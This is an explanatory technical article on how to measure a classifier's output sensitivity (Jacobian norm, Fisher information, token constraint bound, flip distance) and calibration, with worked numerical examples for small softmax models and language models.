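# Jacobian norm, flip distance and perturbation energy as measures of how sensitive a classifier's output distribution is

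## Output probabilities, perturbations and calibration

Jacobian norm, flip distance and perturbation energy measure how easily a classifier's output changes when its input or internal state changes a little. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and most modern ones give a probability for every class instead of just naming one. An image classifier might give 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog". A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it gives each token a probability of coming next.

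The Jacobian norm is the rate at which the logarithm of a class's probability changes when the input or internal state changes very slightly. The flip distance is the size of the smallest change that makes a different class the most probable. The perturbation energy is the total log-probability that a class loses over a series of increasingly large changes. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) uses versions of all three in CCPS, a method that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be right. The Jacobian norm and the flip distance come from earlier research on robustness, the degree to which a prediction stays the same under a stated set of changes.

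### Logits and softmax

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a very small example with two-by-two-pixel images and three classes. Each class has four weights, one per pixel, and a constant called a bias. To compute a class's logit, the classifier multiplies each pixel's value by the class's weight for that pixel, then adds up the four products and the bias. The whole classifier has twelve weights and three biases. A deep network has many layers of computation between the pixels and this step, but the step itself is usually much the same.

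The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, gives an example in which the logits 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The full set of probabilities for one input is the predictive distribution, and the class with the highest probability is the top class.

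The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all six scores above would leave every probability unchanged, because the factor $e^5$ cancels. The difference between the highest and second-highest logit is the logit margin, here 3.2 − 1.2 = 2. It determines the ratio between the two highest probabilities, so the top class is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the second most probable class. The top probability itself also depends on the other logits. A margin of 2 gives a top probability of 0.88 when there are only two classes, but 0.007 when a thousand classes tie for second place.

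Much of what follows uses the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. For class $k$ it is

$$\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A probability of 1 has log-probability 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-probabilities, about −0.30 for 0.74 and about −4.6 for 0.01. Classifiers normally learn by raising the log-probability of the correct class on training examples, so the quantity is already available. It also measures proportional change, so halving a probability always lowers its log-probability by 0.69, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

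### The final hidden state of a language model

In *Large Language Models*, another chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate next-token prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". Their imagined model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The model takes the most probable token or samples one from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

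In a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, each position in the text has a vector (a list of numbers) that every layer updates. The final hidden state is the vector at the last position after the last layer. According to the same textbook's chapter *Transformers*, a linear layer then turns this vector into one logit per token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) writes the linear layer as a set of dot products. Each token $v$ has a learned output vector $w_v$, and its logit is the dot product $w_v \cdot h$ with the final hidden state $h$, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The four-pixel classifier computes its logits the same way, except that it uses pixels instead of a hidden state and adds a bias.

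"Final hidden state" here always means the vector that the output matrix multiplies, after any normalization. The distinction matters in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), which places a layer normalization just before the output matrix to bring the vector to a standard scale. Doubling the vector before this normalization has practically no effect on the logits, while doubling it afterwards doubles all of them.

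Khanmohammadi and colleagues list a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in their experiments, so the output vectors alone contain about 525 million weights. Because there are far more tokens than entries in the hidden state, the logits cannot all move independently, and there are some distributions over the vocabulary that no hidden state can produce. Researchers call this limitation the softmax bottleneck. A change to the hidden state therefore shifts logits across the whole vocabulary at once, by amounts that depend on the output vectors.

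### A three-class example

For an example small enough to check by hand, suppose a model has a hidden state of two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C.

| Class | Output vector | Logit | Exponential of logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.27 | −1.33 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | −4.33 |

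The exponentials add up to 10.24, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. A is the top class, with a logit margin of 1 over B, so A is about 2.7 times as probable as B. A's logit is the first coordinate of the hidden state, B's is the second, and C's is the negative of the first, so any step that raises A's logit lowers C's by the same amount.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is normally the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions at confidence 0.8, of which about eighty should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every confidence level.

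No finite test set has enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check this directly, so the usual measure groups them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

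It is usually reported with two other scores, the Brier score and AUROC. The Brier score is the average of $(c_i - o_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

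Suppose two forecasters judge the same twenty answers. Nine of the first ten answers are right, and six of the second ten.

| Forecaster | Confidence in first ten | Confidence in second ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Miscalibrated | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.215 | 0.70 |

The AUROC is identical because both forecasters rank the first ten answers above the second ten. A forecaster who said 0.75 every time would have an ECE of 0, since fifteen of the twenty answers are right, but an AUROC of 0.5, since a constant score does not rank right answers above wrong ones. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that ECE also does not show whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident. Someone who said 0.7 and 0.4 in the example would be underconfident but would have the same ECE of 0.20 as the overconfident forecaster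 in the table.

The softmax function makes a classifier's outputs add up to 1, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, which requires the outputs to match observed frequencies. Guo and colleagues compared an older five-layer image network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but far too confident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them. They saw signs of this during one stretch of training, when test error fell from 29% to 27% even as the quality of the probabilities on test data got worse. Both networks are now old. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that other researchers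 corroborated some of the findings, and cites a 2019 study in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distribution shift (when the test data differed in kind from the training data).

The simplest way to correct miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive constant $T$, fitted on held-out data. With $T$ = 2, the logits in the three-class example become 1, 0.5 and −1, and A's probability drops from 0.72 to 0.57, but A remains the most probable class. Any positive $T$ preserves the order of the logits, so temperature scaling can change the classifier's confidence without changing its prediction.

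Language models add a difficulty because the probability of a token is not the probability that an answer is right. A model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* may split its probability between "Charles" and "Darwin" as the first word, and a modest probability for each would be weak evidence of whether it will name the right person. In CCPS, a separate small classifier estimates the probability that the whole answer is correct, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues report the ECE, Brier score and AUROC for that probability.

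### Perturbing an input or a hidden state

A perturbation is a vector added to the input or to a hidden state to see how the output changes. Its size is normally its L2 norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The perturbation (3, −4) has L2 norm 5.

Where a perturbation is applied affects what it tests and how easy it is to compute. A change to an image's pixels passes through every layer of the network, so its effect on the output depends on all of them. Text is harder to perturb this way because words are discrete, although one can make a small change to the vector that represents a word in the first layer. A perturbation of the final hidden state passes through only the linear layer and softmax, so it takes little compute and is easy to analyse. But there may be no text that would produce the perturbed state, so a test on hidden states does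 not necessarily show how the model handles reworded questions or typing errors. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their perturbations adversarial, but distinguish them from adversarial attacks, which aim to cause a misclassification with as small a change to the input as possible.

The gradient describes the effect of very small perturbations. It collects the slopes of a function, one for each entry of the input vector. If a class has output vector (3, −4), its logit at a hidden state $(x, y)$ is $3x - 4y$, so the slopes are 3 and −4 and the gradient is the output vector itself. The gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest, and its L2 norm, 5, is the rise per unit of distance in that direction. The logit falls fastest in the opposite direction. For a function with several outputs, the gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. With a single output,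 the Jacobian is just the gradient, which is why the gradient's length is called the "Jacobian norm". A logit has the same gradient everywhere because it is linear in the hidden state, but the softmax makes a log-probability nonlinear, so its gradient at one point is reliable only for small steps from that point.

A probability alone does not show how easily it would change. In the three-class example, suppose A's output vector is (3, −4) instead of (1, 0), with everything else unchanged. At $h$ = (2, 1), A's logit is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2, as before, so A's probability is still 0.72, and the other probabilities and the logit margin are also the same. The two versions differ once the perturbation (0, 0.3) is added to the hidden state. In the original, A's logit stays at 2 and B's rises to 1.3, so A remains the most likely class with probability 0.66. In the altered version, A's logit falls to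 0.8, and B becomes the most likely class with probability 0.61.

The probabilities depend only on the values of the logits, while the response to a perturbation depends on how fast those values change, which depends on the weights. A high probability offers some protection because the logits must change more before another class can overtake, but it does not determine how large a perturbation is needed to change them that much. Better calibration would not determine this either, because two classifiers that gave identical probabilities on every input in a test set would have identical ECE, Brier score and AUROC, however differently they behaved a short distance away from those inputs.

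## Jacobian norm of the log-probability

The Jacobian norm of a class is the length of the gradient of its log-probability. For class $k$ and final hidden state $h$ it is

$$\|\nabla_h \log p_k\|_2$$

A very small step changes the log-probability by at most the size of the step times this norm. If the norm is 0.39, a step of size 0.01 changes the log-probability by at most about 0.004, and so changes the probability by at most about 0.4% of its value. The class of interest is usually the top class or, in a language model, the token the model outputs.

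Researchers also use the term "Jacobian norm" for several related quantities. Some differentiate logits or probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and some include every class instead of one. They may perturb the input or the hidden state, and they may use different norms for the matrix of derivatives. These choices can change which of two predictions looks more sensitive.

### Variants of the measure

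The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm times the probability itself:

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \nabla \log p_k$$

An unlikely class can have a small probability gradient even if its probability doubles over a short distance, because doubling 0.001 adds only 0.001. The log-probability gradient measures the proportional change instead.

Logits contain information that the softmax discards. Adding one fixed vector to every output vector adds the same amount to every logit, so the probabilities stay the same at every hidden state, but the gradient of each logit changes. The logit Jacobian could therefore become arbitrarily large without affecting the predictions.

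By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input $x$ is $\nabla_x \log p_k = M^\top \nabla_h \log p_k$, where $M$ is the Jacobian of the final hidden state $h$ with respect to $x$. The earlier layers can stretch or shrink a perturbation before it reaches the output layer, so a prediction that looks stable at $h$ may still be sensitive to small changes in the input.

For a classifier with several outputs, the Jacobian is a matrix $J$ with one row per class. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it lengthens any perturbation, so it describes the worst direction. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, describes the average over random directions. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that if a tiny Gaussian perturbation has independent entries with mean zero and variance $\epsilon$, the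 expected squared change in the output is about $\epsilon\|J\|_F^2$. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, and both equal the L2 norm when the matrix has a single row.

### The gradient for a linear output layer

At the final hidden state the gradient has a simple formula. Since the logit of class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h$, its log-probability is

$$\log p_k = w_k \cdot h - \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}$$

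The gradient of the first term is the output vector $w_k$. For the second term, the derivative of the logarithm puts the sum in the denominator, and the derivative of each exponential brings down its output vector:

$$\nabla_h \log \sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h} = \frac{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}\, w_j}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}} = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

This is the average of all output vectors, weighted by probability. Writing $\mu$ for this average gives

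$$\nabla_h \log p_k = w_k - \mu$$

A bias would change the probabilities but not the form of the result. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) derives the same formula for perturbations of the input to any softmax classifier, with the gradients of the logits in place of the output vectors.

In the three-class example, the probabilities are 0.721 for A, 0.265 for B and 0.013 for C. The average output vector is

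$$\mu = 0.721\,(1, 0) + 0.265\,(0, 1) + 0.013\,(-1, 0) \approx (0.708,\ 0.265)$$

The gradient for A is (1, 0) − (0.708, 0.265) = (0.292, −0.265), so its Jacobian norm is about 0.39. The same calculation gives 1.02 for B and 1.73 for C. The less likely classes have larger norms here because their output vectors are farther from the average, in which A has the most weight.

The gradient's prediction can be checked with the perturbation (0, 0.3), which raises B's logit and leaves A's unchanged. The predicted change in A's log-probability is −0.265 × 0.3 = −0.080, and the exact change is −0.089. In the altered version of the example, where A's output vector is (3, −4), the probabilities at $h$ are the same but A's Jacobian norm is 1.62, about four times as large. For the same perturbation, the gradient predicts a change of −0.41, and the exact change is −0.67. The norm correctly ranks the altered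 version as more sensitive, but the linear prediction already misses much of the drop.

Another way to write the gradient shows how confidence enters:

$$w_k - \mu = (1 - p_k)\,(w_k - \bar{w}_{-k})$$

Here $\bar{w}_{-k}$ is the average output vector of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The norm is the total probability of those classes times the distance from $w_k$ to $\bar{w}_{-k}$. For A these factors are 0.279 and 1.416. As $p_k$ approaches 1, the norm approaches 0, so a confident prediction tends to have a small Jacobian norm whatever the output vectors are. For a given $p_k$, the norm depends only on the distance.

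The table compares the variants for the original example at $h = (2, 1)$.

| Outputs differentiated | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| All log-probabilities | 2.05 | 1.87 |
| All probabilities | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| All logits | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The close match between the rows for A's log-probability and for all probabilities is a coincidence. C accounts for 71% of the squared Frobenius norm of the log-probabilities, although its probability is 1%. In a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand tokens, very unlikely tokens could dominate that norm, which is a good reason to use a single log-probability or to weight the classes by their probabilities.

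### Input Fisher information

The input Fisher information does weight the classes by probability. Writing $g_k$ for the gradient of $\log p_k$, it is the matrix

$$F = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top$$

The outer product $g_k g_k^\top$ is a square matrix containing the product of every pair of entries of $g_k$. For a perturbation $\delta$, $\delta^\top F \delta$ equals $\sum_k p_k (g_k \cdot \delta)^2$, which is the average squared change in log-probability to first order. The word "input" distinguishes $F$ from the better-known Fisher information for a model's weights. The same definition also works for a hidden state.

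$F$ also determines how far a small perturbation moves the whole predictive distribution, as measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. The KL divergence from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. For a small perturbation of $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\bigr) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta$$

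The linear output layer makes the derivation short. The gradient $w_k - \mu$ changes with $h$ only because $\mu$ does, and the derivative of $\mu$ with respect to $h$ is exactly $F$. Every class's log-probability therefore has the same curvature:

$$\log p_k(h+\delta) \approx \log p_k(h) + g_k \cdot \delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F \delta$$

The KL divergence is the average drop in log-probability, weighted by the original probabilities. The linear terms cancel in this average because $\sum_k p_k (w_k - \mu) = 0$, so only the last term remains. For the perturbation (0, 0.3) in the original example, the approximation gives 0.0088, and the exact divergence is 0.0092.

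At the final hidden state, $F$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the predictive distribution, as *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) notes. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$, where the rows of $W$ are the output vectors and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of token probabilities. The distribution is sensitive if likely tokens have widely spread output vectors, and insensitive in any direction where those vectors do not differ.

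The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches without rotating, and the eigenvalues are the stretch factors. In the three-class example, the larger eigenvalue is 0.403, in the direction (0.74, −0.67), which raises A's logit and lowers B's. The other eigenvalue is 0.025, so a small step along the first direction produces about 16 times the KL divergence of an equal step at right angles to it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) uses eigenvectors of $F$ to identify the directions in a language model's hidden state that most affect the predicted token distribution.

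The largest eigenvalue also serves as a robustness score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, average it over a set of images, and a high average indicates a sensitive network. They call it the first robustness metric based on the spectral norm of this matrix, but the underlying idea is older. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, attacked classifiers along the first eigenvector and used the eigenvalues to detect attacks. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information Matrix*, penalized the trace of the matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues) during training, because the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the trace.

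Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary image network, ResNet18, with a version trained on images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small changes that cause misclassification. With this training, the average eigenvalue fell from 2.38 to 0.82, and the attack's success rate fell from 94% to 30%. Projected gradient descent, a different attack, still succeeded against the trained version 87% of the time, so the lower eigenvalue did not indicate resistance to attacks in general.

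Their comparison of four architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, also gives mixed support. DenseNet121 had the largest average eigenvalue and the highest success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and VGG16 had the lowest of both. But the vision transformer had a smaller average eigenvalue than ResNet18 (0.61 against 0.77) and a higher attack success rate (39% against 23%). Averaging the reciprocal of the eigenvalue reproduces the attack's ranking, but that average is very sensitive to eigenvalues near zero. Images with such eigenvalues must have dominated it for VGG16, where it was about 97,686 although the average eigenvalue was 0.09. Zhang and colleagues had also predicted from the structure of the networks that VGG16 would be the second least robust of the four, but it was the most robust by both scores.

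Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, use the leading eigenvectors to study individual predictions. They split a medical image, such as a retinal scan, into a component along the most sensitive directions and a remainder. Perturbing the sensitive component affected the classifiers' confidence and accuracy more than perturbing the remainder. With two classes there is only one sensitive direction, and the matrix reduces to

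$$F = p_1 p_2\, \nabla s\, \nabla s^\top$$

where $s$ is the difference between the two logits.

Sengupta and Anastasio caution that the eigenvalues describe only very small perturbations. For larger ones, the effect on confidence and accuracy also depends on the margin, the curvature of the classifier and the sign of the perturbation. $F$ gives the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$, although one may increase the margin and the other reduce it.

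### Computing the norms

At the final hidden state, the Jacobian norm of one class can be computed without automatic differentiation. The program averages the output vectors, weighted by the class probabilities, subtracts this average from $w_k$ and takes the length of the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 525 million output weights, computing the average takes about as many multiplications as computing the logits once.

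When the perturbation is applied to the input, the derivative has to be computed through the whole network. Automatic differentiation works backwards from a single output number, so one backward pass gives the gradient of one log-probability with respect to the whole input. The full Jacobian needs one pass per class, which is easy for a medical classifier with three classes, slow for an image network with a thousand and impractical for a language model with 128,256 tokens.

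Random projections avoid this cost when only the Frobenius norm is needed. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw a random vector $v$ of length 1 with one entry per class and differentiate the single number $v \cdot z$, where $z$ is the vector of logits. One backward pass gives the projected Jacobian $v^\top J$. For $C$ classes,

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\,\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2$$

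The formula holds because a random direction weights every class equally on average, with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ equal to the identity matrix divided by $C$. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of projections, so halving it takes four times as many projections.

Hoffman and colleagues used the estimate in a training penalty, where errors partly cancel across the images in a batch. With batches of 100 handwritten digits, one projection per image gave nearly the same results as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and at most about twice as long in their experiments. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already found that a random projection could replace the full norm in training without loss of accuracy. A single prediction has no batch to average over, so a reliable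 value may need many projections.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) instead draws a Gaussian vector $u$ in the input space and uses a forward pass to compute $Ju$, the rate at which the outputs change in that direction. The average of $\|Ju\|_2^2$ over many draws is again the squared Frobenius norm.

The largest eigenvalue of $F$ is harder to compute. For $d$ pixels, $F$ has $d^2$ entries, too many to store for an ordinary image. Sengupta and Anastasio form a matrix $G$ whose columns are the class gradients, each multiplied by the square root of the class's probability, so that $F = GG^\top$. The much smaller matrix $G^\top G$, with one row and column per class, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Most of the computation is then finding one gradient per class.

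Zhang and colleagues also use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the leading eigenvector. On 500 images from CIFAR-100, their calculation for ResNet18 took about 2.8 times as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tests sensitivity directly.

Zhang and colleagues propose another estimate for models whose gradients are unavailable. It compares the log-probabilities at two points on opposite sides of the input and repeats this in random directions. For ResNet18 on medical images, this estimate was 0.0056, while the gradient-based value was 5.95. It falls far short of the largest eigenvalue because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never line up with the most sensitive one. Zhang and colleagues point out that medical images were more sensitive than CIFAR-100 under both methods, but agreement on the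 order of two datasets is weak evidence that the gradient-free estimate can replace the gradient-based one.

### The token constraint bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn a Jacobian norm into a stability score for language models. They take the Jacobian $J$ of all token probabilities with respect to the final hidden state and divide a tolerance $\epsilon$ by its Frobenius norm:

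$$\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J\|_F} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\, \|w_i - \mu\|_2^2}}$$

The sum follows from the gradient formula, since the row for token $i$ is $p_i(w_i - \mu)$. To first order, no perturbation smaller than $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ can move the probability vector by more than $\epsilon$ in L2 norm, so a larger $\delta_{\mathrm{TCB}}$ indicates greater stability.

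The squared probabilities make likely tokens count much more than unlikely ones. The trace of $F$ at the hidden state is a similar sum, $\sum_i p_i\|w_i - \mu\|_2^2$, but weighted by unsquared probabilities. In the three-class example, the sum with squared probabilities is 0.155 and the trace is 0.428. Liu and colleagues explain the distinction, although they equate the two in one appendix equation.

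With $\epsilon = 1$, the value they use throughout, the bound for the example is about 2.5, but a smaller perturbation can change the top class. The perturbation (−0.6, 0.6) has size 0.85 and changes the logits to 1.4 for A, 1.6 for B and −1.4 for C, so B becomes the top class. A tolerance of 1 is too large for a first-order approximation, because two probability vectors are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. Liu and colleagues say that relative values matter more than absolute ones, and the bound is best read as the reciprocal of a Jacobian norm.

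In one experiment, they isolated the effect of the output vectors by keeping each prompt's hidden state and probabilities fixed while moving the output vectors of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's vector, or away from it by the same amount. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away. This is the same effect as in the altered three-class example, where the Jacobian norm quadrupled although the probabilities were unchanged.

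Across real prompts, the bound also depends strongly on the shape of the distribution. Liu and colleagues measure this shape with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and $n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. They computed the correlations below for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts | Number | Correlation of bound with effective vocabulary size | Correlation of bound with logit margin |
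|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 309 | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| High-confidence | 360 | 0.08 | 0.62 |

For high-confidence predictions, the bound rises with the margin, as one would expect of a stability score. Almost all the probability belongs to one token, $\mu$ is close to that token's output vector, and the remaining sum depends on the squared probabilities of the competitors, which shrink exponentially as the margin grows. When many tokens share the probability, the bound instead grows roughly as the square root of the effective vocabulary size. On the diverse prompts, it therefore tended to be higher when the model was less certain and the margin was smaller.

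An artificial example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, the hidden state has 1,000 entries, and each token's logit equals the corresponding entry. The output vectors then all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In the uncertain case, the first entry is 0.01 and the others are 0, so the first token is barely ahead. In the confident case, the first entry is 10 and the others are still 0.

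| | Uncertain | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of top token | 0.001 | 0.957 |
| Logit margin | 0.01 | 10 |
| Token constraint bound, $\epsilon = 1$ | 31.6 | 24.1 |
| Jacobian norm of top token's log-probability | 1.00 | 0.043 |
| Largest eigenvalue of $F$ | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| Trace of $F$ | 0.999 | 0.085 |

The bound implies that the uncertain prediction is more stable, although a step of size 0.008 can change its top token, while the confident prediction requires a step of more than 7. The calculation is correct, but it concerns the whole probability vector. When each token has a probability near 0.001, a small perturbation can reorder the tokens while hardly changing that vector. The Jacobian norm of the top token's log-probability is larger for the uncertain prediction because it measures proportional change.

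The largest eigenvalue of $F$ fails here in the same way as the bound. When the output is nearly uniform over 1,000 classes, the trace of $F$ is large, but it is spread over 999 directions, so no single eigenvalue is large. Zhang and colleagues describe nearly uniform outputs as a region of high Fisher information, where small perturbations can easily flip the prediction. This is right for two classes, since $p_1p_2$ is greatest when both probabilities are one half.

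The bound also does not indicate whether an answer is right. Liu and colleagues gave the model a word problem in which Felix earns 25 cents for each branch he trims. With the original wording, the model answered correctly and the bound was 8.2. After they added an irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, the answers were wrong and the bound rose to 47. A different prompt that still included the remark also led to wrong answers, with a bound of about 49,450.

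Liu and colleagues nevertheless found the bound useful for choosing prompts. They compared prompts selected for a high probability of the correct answer with prompts selected with the help of the bound. Average accuracy was similar, at 70% and 72%, but worst-case accuracy under rewording and other small changes was 40% for the first set and 65% for the second. Since they selected the second set for accuracy as well as for a high bound, the comparison does not isolate the bound's contribution. Their main experiments also use only one model.

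### Sensitivity and generalization

Novak and colleagues had earlier used Jacobian norms to study whether less sensitive networks generalize better, meaning that their accuracy drops less from training images to new ones. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks with different sizes, optimizers and other settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To separate generalization from success in training, they mostly compared networks that classified every training image correctly, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10.

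They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of all class probabilities with respect to the input, averaged over test images. Networks with lower norms tended to have smaller gaps between training and test accuracy, on these datasets and on two others. The researchers also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as whether the training labels were real or random. In each comparison, the change that improved generalization also lowered the norm. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks, then standard for images, and found that sensitivity to random input changes predicted test loss even when measured before training.

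Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted generalization less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, which suggests that the relationship depends partly on the network's confidence and not only on how fast its logits change. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* had reported a slight advantage for logits, but it used the Jacobian as a training penalty, and a quantity can be useful to penalize without being the best predictor of how well different networks generalize.

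For individual images the relationship is weaker. If the logit gradients of all classes have similar lengths, the length of the gradient of the correct class's probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is small whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong. Novak and colleagues found that most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. They still suggested that the norm was promising for confidence estimation, and CCPS later used a version of it with other features for that purpose.

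## Flip distance to a different top class

The flip distance of a prediction is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the top class. Writing $\hat{k}(h)$ for the top class at hidden state $h$, it is

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{k}(h+\delta) \neq \hat{k}(h)$$

The same definition works for an input $x$. The minimum covers every direction and every other class, so the flip distance describes the worst case. Any smaller perturbation, whether from an attacker, noise or rounding, leaves the top class unchanged, although it may still change the probabilities a lot. At exactly the flip distance two classes tie, and changing the top class takes a slightly larger step. Temperature scaling doesn't affect the flip distance, because it never changes which class is on top.

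Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this definition for image classifiers and call the distance the classifier's robustness at a given image. To compare networks, they divide each image's flip distance by the image's L2 norm and average the ratios over a test set.

### The exact formula for a linear output layer

At the final hidden state, the flip distance has an exact formula. Suppose $k$ is the top class and $j$ is a rival. The gap between their logits is $z_k - z_j$, and a perturbation $\delta$ closes it when

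$$(w_j - w_k) \cdot \delta = z_k - z_j$$

The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that maximum only when they point the same way. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap therefore points in the direction $w_j - w_k$, and its length is the gap divided by $\|w_k - w_j\|_2$. The flip distance is the smallest such length over all rivals:

$$\min_{j \neq k} \frac{z_k - z_j}{\|w_k - w_j\|_2}$$

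In the three-class example, the logit gap between A and B is 1 and their output vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so B ties with A at a distance of 0.707. The gap between A and C is 4 and their output vectors are 2 apart, so C ties with A at a distance of 2. The flip distance is the smaller of these distances, 0.707. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5) achieves it by moving the hidden state to (1.5, 1.5), where A and B both have a logit of 1.5.

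Making C the top class takes a step of at least $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, rather than 2. The step (−2, 0) gives A and C equal logits of 0, but B's logit is still 1. The formula still holds, because the rival with the smallest value is always the first to tie with the top class.

In the altered version of the example, where A's output vector is (3, −4), the gap to B is still 1 but the two output vectors are 5.83 apart, so the flip distance falls to 0.17.

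The nearest rival need not be the runner-up. Suppose the hidden state is (−2, −1) and there are three tokens, X, Y and Z.

| Token | Output vector | Logit | Probability | Distance to a tie with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.88 | |
| Y | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Z | (0, 8) | −8 | 0.0003 | 1 |

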